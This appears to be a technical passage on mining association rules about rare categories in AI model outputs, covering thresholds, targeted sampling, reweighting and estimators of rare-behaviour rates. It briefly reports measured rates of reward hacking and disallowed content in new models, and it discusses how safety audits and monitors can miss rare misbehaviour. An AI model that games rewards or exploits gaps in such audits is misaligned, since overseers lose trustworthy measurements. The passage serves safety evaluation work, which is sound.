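The weak point of this approach is that the thresholds are hard to choose. Hahsler considers it an open question how to find the best values when there are too many attributes to set the thresholds by hand. *Mining association rules with multiple minimum supports* (Hu and Chen, 2004) offers a way to tune them.

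A rare attribute's low threshold also applies to every set that contains it. Belaid and Lazaar (2021), in *Frequent Itemset Mining with Multiple Minimum Supports*, give the example of a car, with a threshold of 1, and bread, with a threshold of 1,000, where one purchase of both is enough for the pair to pass. They let the user forbid sets whose items' thresholds differ by more than some limit. That would be a mistake for model outputs, because a rule such as D ⇒ M links a rare category to a common one by design. It is better to keep such pairs and use a test against independence to remove the meaningless ones.

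### Replacing support with correlation

Another option is to drop minimum support and ask how closely the attributes in a set go together. *All-confidence* is the lowest confidence of any rule that uses all the attributes in the set Z. *Bond* is the share of responses with all of them among those with at least one:

$$\text{all-confidence}(Z) = \frac{s(Z)}{\max_{a \in Z} s(a)}, \qquad \text{bond}(Z) = \frac{s(Z)}{|\{g : g \text{ has some attribute in } Z\}|}$$

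Adding an attribute can't raise either measure, so once a set falls below the minimum, the search can skip all larger sets that contain it, as it does with support. *Caractérisation et Extraction des représentations concises des Motifs Corrélés* (Bouasker, 2016) uses bond to find sets that are rare but strongly correlated. One motivation is medicine, where a rare combination of symptoms can be informative.

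These measures suit two rare attributes that tend to occur together. If each appeared in 20 responses and 16 had both, all-confidence would be 0.80 and bond would be 16/24, or 0.67. They work badly when a rare category falls within a common one. M and D score only 20/200, or 0.10, on both measures, even though D ⇒ M has no exceptions. *Any-confidence*, the highest confidence of any rule from the set, would give that pair a score of 1, but adding an attribute can raise it, so a program can't skip larger sets just because a smaller one scores low. None of these measures protects against chance matches between very rare attributes.

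### Thresholds derived from the data

Kirsch, Mitzenmacher and colleagues, in *An Efficient Rigorous Approach for Identifying Statistically Significant Frequent Itemsets*, choose the minimum support from the table itself. They count how many sets of a fixed size, such as pairs, reach a given support, and compare that count with the number expected in random tables where each attribute keeps its frequency but occurs independently of the others.

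In the paper's example, a million purchases involve 1,000 products, each of which appears in one of every 1,000 purchases. A given pair should occur together about once by chance, and has a probability of about 0.00008 of occurring seven or more times. Since there are 499,500 pairs, about 42 should reach seven by chance. If 45 pairs reached seven in the real data, most would probably be coincidences, but if 300 did, most would be real. The method tries a short series of increasing thresholds and picks the first at which the real count is high enough compared with chance, while also limiting the false discovery rate.

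The resulting thresholds vary widely. On one dataset of 59,602 records, the method gave 276 for pairs, 23 for sets of three and 5 for sets of four. On a dataset of supermarket purchases, it found no suitable threshold for pairs or sets of three.

The method isn't designed for rare categories, because it works only at supports that sets would seldom reach by chance. In the illustrative table, M and W should occur together in 41 responses by chance, so the threshold for pairs must be above 41. This excludes every pair with D, since none can occur in more than 20 responses. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they miss significant sets with low support, but argue that any search for them would probably take a great deal of computation.

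Hahsler's method sets a separate threshold for each set that the search tries to extend. It fits a model of how often attributes would occur if they were independent, allowing for a few common attributes and many rare ones. For the responses that name a dose, for example, the model would predict how many other attributes appear by chance in at least three of them, at least four, and so on. The threshold is the lowest count at which chance explains an acceptably small share of the attributes that reach it. The user chooses that share, which is easier to interpret than a minimum support. Fitting the model requires many attributes, so the method would suit autoencoder features better than a table with 20 attributes.

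An analyst can also avoid choosing a single threshold by finding the best result at each one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, look for the subgroup of at least each minimum size whose outcomes differ most from the overall distribution. In the illustrative table, the best premise for outcome W is D (confidence 0.80) for minimums up to 20 responses, and M (confidence 0.73) for minimums from 21 to 200. Listing both results includes the rare category, D, without dropping the common one, M.

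The usual alternative is a score that multiplies a group's size by how much it deviates, as leverage does. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues compared a real subgroup covering 8% of the population with a spurious one covering 15%. When the real group had 30 cases in the sample, such a score ranked the spurious group higher more than 20% of the time.

They also prove a result that makes the search easier. If the population divides into groups, and outcomes have the same distribution throughout each group, the best subgroup at any threshold consists of whole groups plus part of at most one more. Their program learns the groups with a decision tree and then combines them. It had the best average rank on 19 benchmark datasets. But D's lead over M in the illustrative table could easily be due to chance, so the analyst still has to test any subgroup chosen from the list.

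### Merging rare categories or naming them in advance

Merging rare categories into a broader one makes them easier to study. Huang and colleagues grouped their 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. The 266 clusters average about 12 values each. A value that appears in 0.01% of conversations covers 31 conversations, so 12 such values could together cover about 370.

Once rare items are merged, the search can no longer find rules about them individually, as Liu, Hsu and Ma point out. Merging D into M leaves a rule with a confidence of 0.73, and the four responses that name a dose without a referral are hidden among its 54 exceptions. If one member of a cluster is much more common than the rest, the merged rule mostly describes that member. Han (1999) used a different support threshold at each level of a category hierarchy. This allows a compromise in which the analyst searches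 the broad categories first, then uses a lower threshold inside the ones that matter.

Naming the important rare rules before looking at the data is often more effective. Suppose a safety team lists ten rules about dangerous behaviour and reserves half the permitted error rate for them. Each rule then needs 57 cases without an exception to support "confidence above 0.9", instead of the 182 it would need as one of the 10,485,740 candidates in the search. The search uses the other half of the error rate, which raises the requirement for its candidates only from 182 cases to 189.

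Such a list contains only the categories someone thought of. In its deployment study, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour and fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes. The procedure also includes an open-ended audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, which OpenAI reports would have caught one in GPT-5.1 before its release.

### Sampling within a rare category

When a random sample of outputs contains too few cases with the premise X, the analyst can collect more. If the extra cases are drawn at random from all outputs with X, the share that have Y still estimates the rule's confidence. For example, if 240 of 300 responses that name a dose refer the user to a professional, the estimate is 0.80, give or take about 0.05.

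This kind of sampling distorts support and lift. The table below shows the effect of adding 180 randomly chosen dose-naming responses to the 1,000 illustrative ones, assuming the extra responses follow the same proportions. The last column instead uses a sample chosen by conclusion, with all 206 responses that have W and a random 206 that don't.

| Quantity | Original table | Extra responses with D | Equal numbers with and without W |
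|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with D | 2.0% | 16.9% | 4.1% |
| Confidence of D ⇒ W | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Lift of D ⇒ W | 3.88 | 2.70 | 1.88 |
| Confidence of M ⇒ W | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Confidence of W ⇒ D | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Odds ratio of D and W | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

Adding responses with D preserves confidence only for rules that have D in their premise. It changes the confidence of M ⇒ W because responses that name a dose become overrepresented within M. Selecting responses by W distorts the confidence of every rule that concludes W, but preserves the confidence of the reverse rules, which have W as their premise. Both samples preserve the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of W among responses with D (16 to 4) divided by the odds of W among the rest (190 to 790).

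*Reweighting* can undo the distortion if the analyst knows how much more likely some responses were to enter the sample. The enlarged table has 200 responses with D where the original had 20, so each response with D should count as a tenth of a response. The weighted confidence of M ⇒ W is then (130 + 16)/(180 + 20), or 0.73 again. However, the weights depend on the true share of D. Finding 20 cases in 1,000 is compatible with a share from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the extra cases of D don't narrow that range.

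Huang and colleagues used sampling within X to get around their privacy limits. They sorted a second sample by how Claude responded to the user's values, then extracted values separately for each type of response. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive responses and 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Strong resistance occurred in 3.0% of the original conversations, but the rule's confidence doesn't depend on that share.

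Incident reports and collections of difficult prompts are usually selected by conclusion. For example, one OpenAI evaluation consists of real prompts that previously led to misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues used it to predict whether each type of disallowed content would become more or less common in a new model. Among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 54% of the time. They also took a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. This method got the direction right 92% of the time.

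Predicting the actual rates was harder. In 11 of 20 categories, this simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change did. Its worst error was for a form of reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task properly), with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved.

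Writing new prompts to elicit X may change the kind of X that the analyst gets. Suppose that of the 20 illustrative responses that name a dose, ten answered a direct question about dosage and ten gave the dose unprompted. The model referred the user to a professional in nine of the first group and seven of the second, so the rule's confidence in the original population is 0.80. An analyst who only asks about doses directly will get a confidence of about 0.90, however many responses they collect. Random selection from real conversations avoids this. If that isn't possible, the analyst should read some of the elicited cases alongside natural ones.

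### Estimating the rate of a rare output

Ordinary sampling may take a million outputs to measure an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate probabilities far too low to measure that way. Most of them estimate how often X occurs, but rule mining also needs examples of X to check for Y.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the first response is harmless. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, it approximately follows

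$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = A \ln n + B$$

The method fits A and B to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extrapolates to larger numbers of prompts. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. It assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same population. A developer can use it to predict that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to predict what else those responses will contain.

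In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into more likely steps. If 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those more than 2,000, and 10% of those more than 4,000, then 0.1% exceed 4,000. Their method concentrates on the prompts that pass each step and can need as few as 200 evaluations. It also collects examples that an analyst could check for Y. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution of token sequences, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

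The weighted ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues works on one prompt at a time. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies promising responses and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimated probability unbiased. This comes closest to what rule mining needs, because the final responses are real outputs with known weights. The weighted share of responses with both X and Y, divided by the weighted share with X, estimates the rule's confidence for that prompt. But copies share their opening text, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues also guided the process with the model's internal activations, which outside auditors often can't see.

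Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ that a very small model will produce a particular next token. They sample internal activations instead of text, so their method produces no responses to label with Y.

These methods could help an analyst decide whether a rare category justifies targeted sampling. Only the weighted ensemble can currently replace targeted sampling for estimating a rule's confidence on natural prompts.

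### Missing a real rule or reporting a false one

How low to set the threshold finally depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a candidate rule has a probability q of being true, following up a false lead costs F, and missing a true rule costs M*. Following it up is worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{F}{F + M^*}$$

If a false lead wastes an hour and a missed rule does as much harm as 50 lost hours, the analyst should follow up any lead with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being real. Most leads will then be false, so this standard suits only a list that someone will check by hand.

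The same trade-off affects the choice between estimation methods. Parulekar and Liu score estimates with a formula that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Under one standard setting, the formula penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. When they penalized both errors about equally, their method generally did best. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method.

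Accepting a false rule sometimes means missing a true one. A random audit of 250 responses, drawn from a population like the illustrative table, has a 37% chance of containing none that name a dose without sending the user to a professional. The rule D ⇒ W would then appear to have no exceptions. No test could justify that conclusion from only about four or five cases, but a report that gave the confidence as 100% without the number of cases would hide the behaviour a safety team was looking for.
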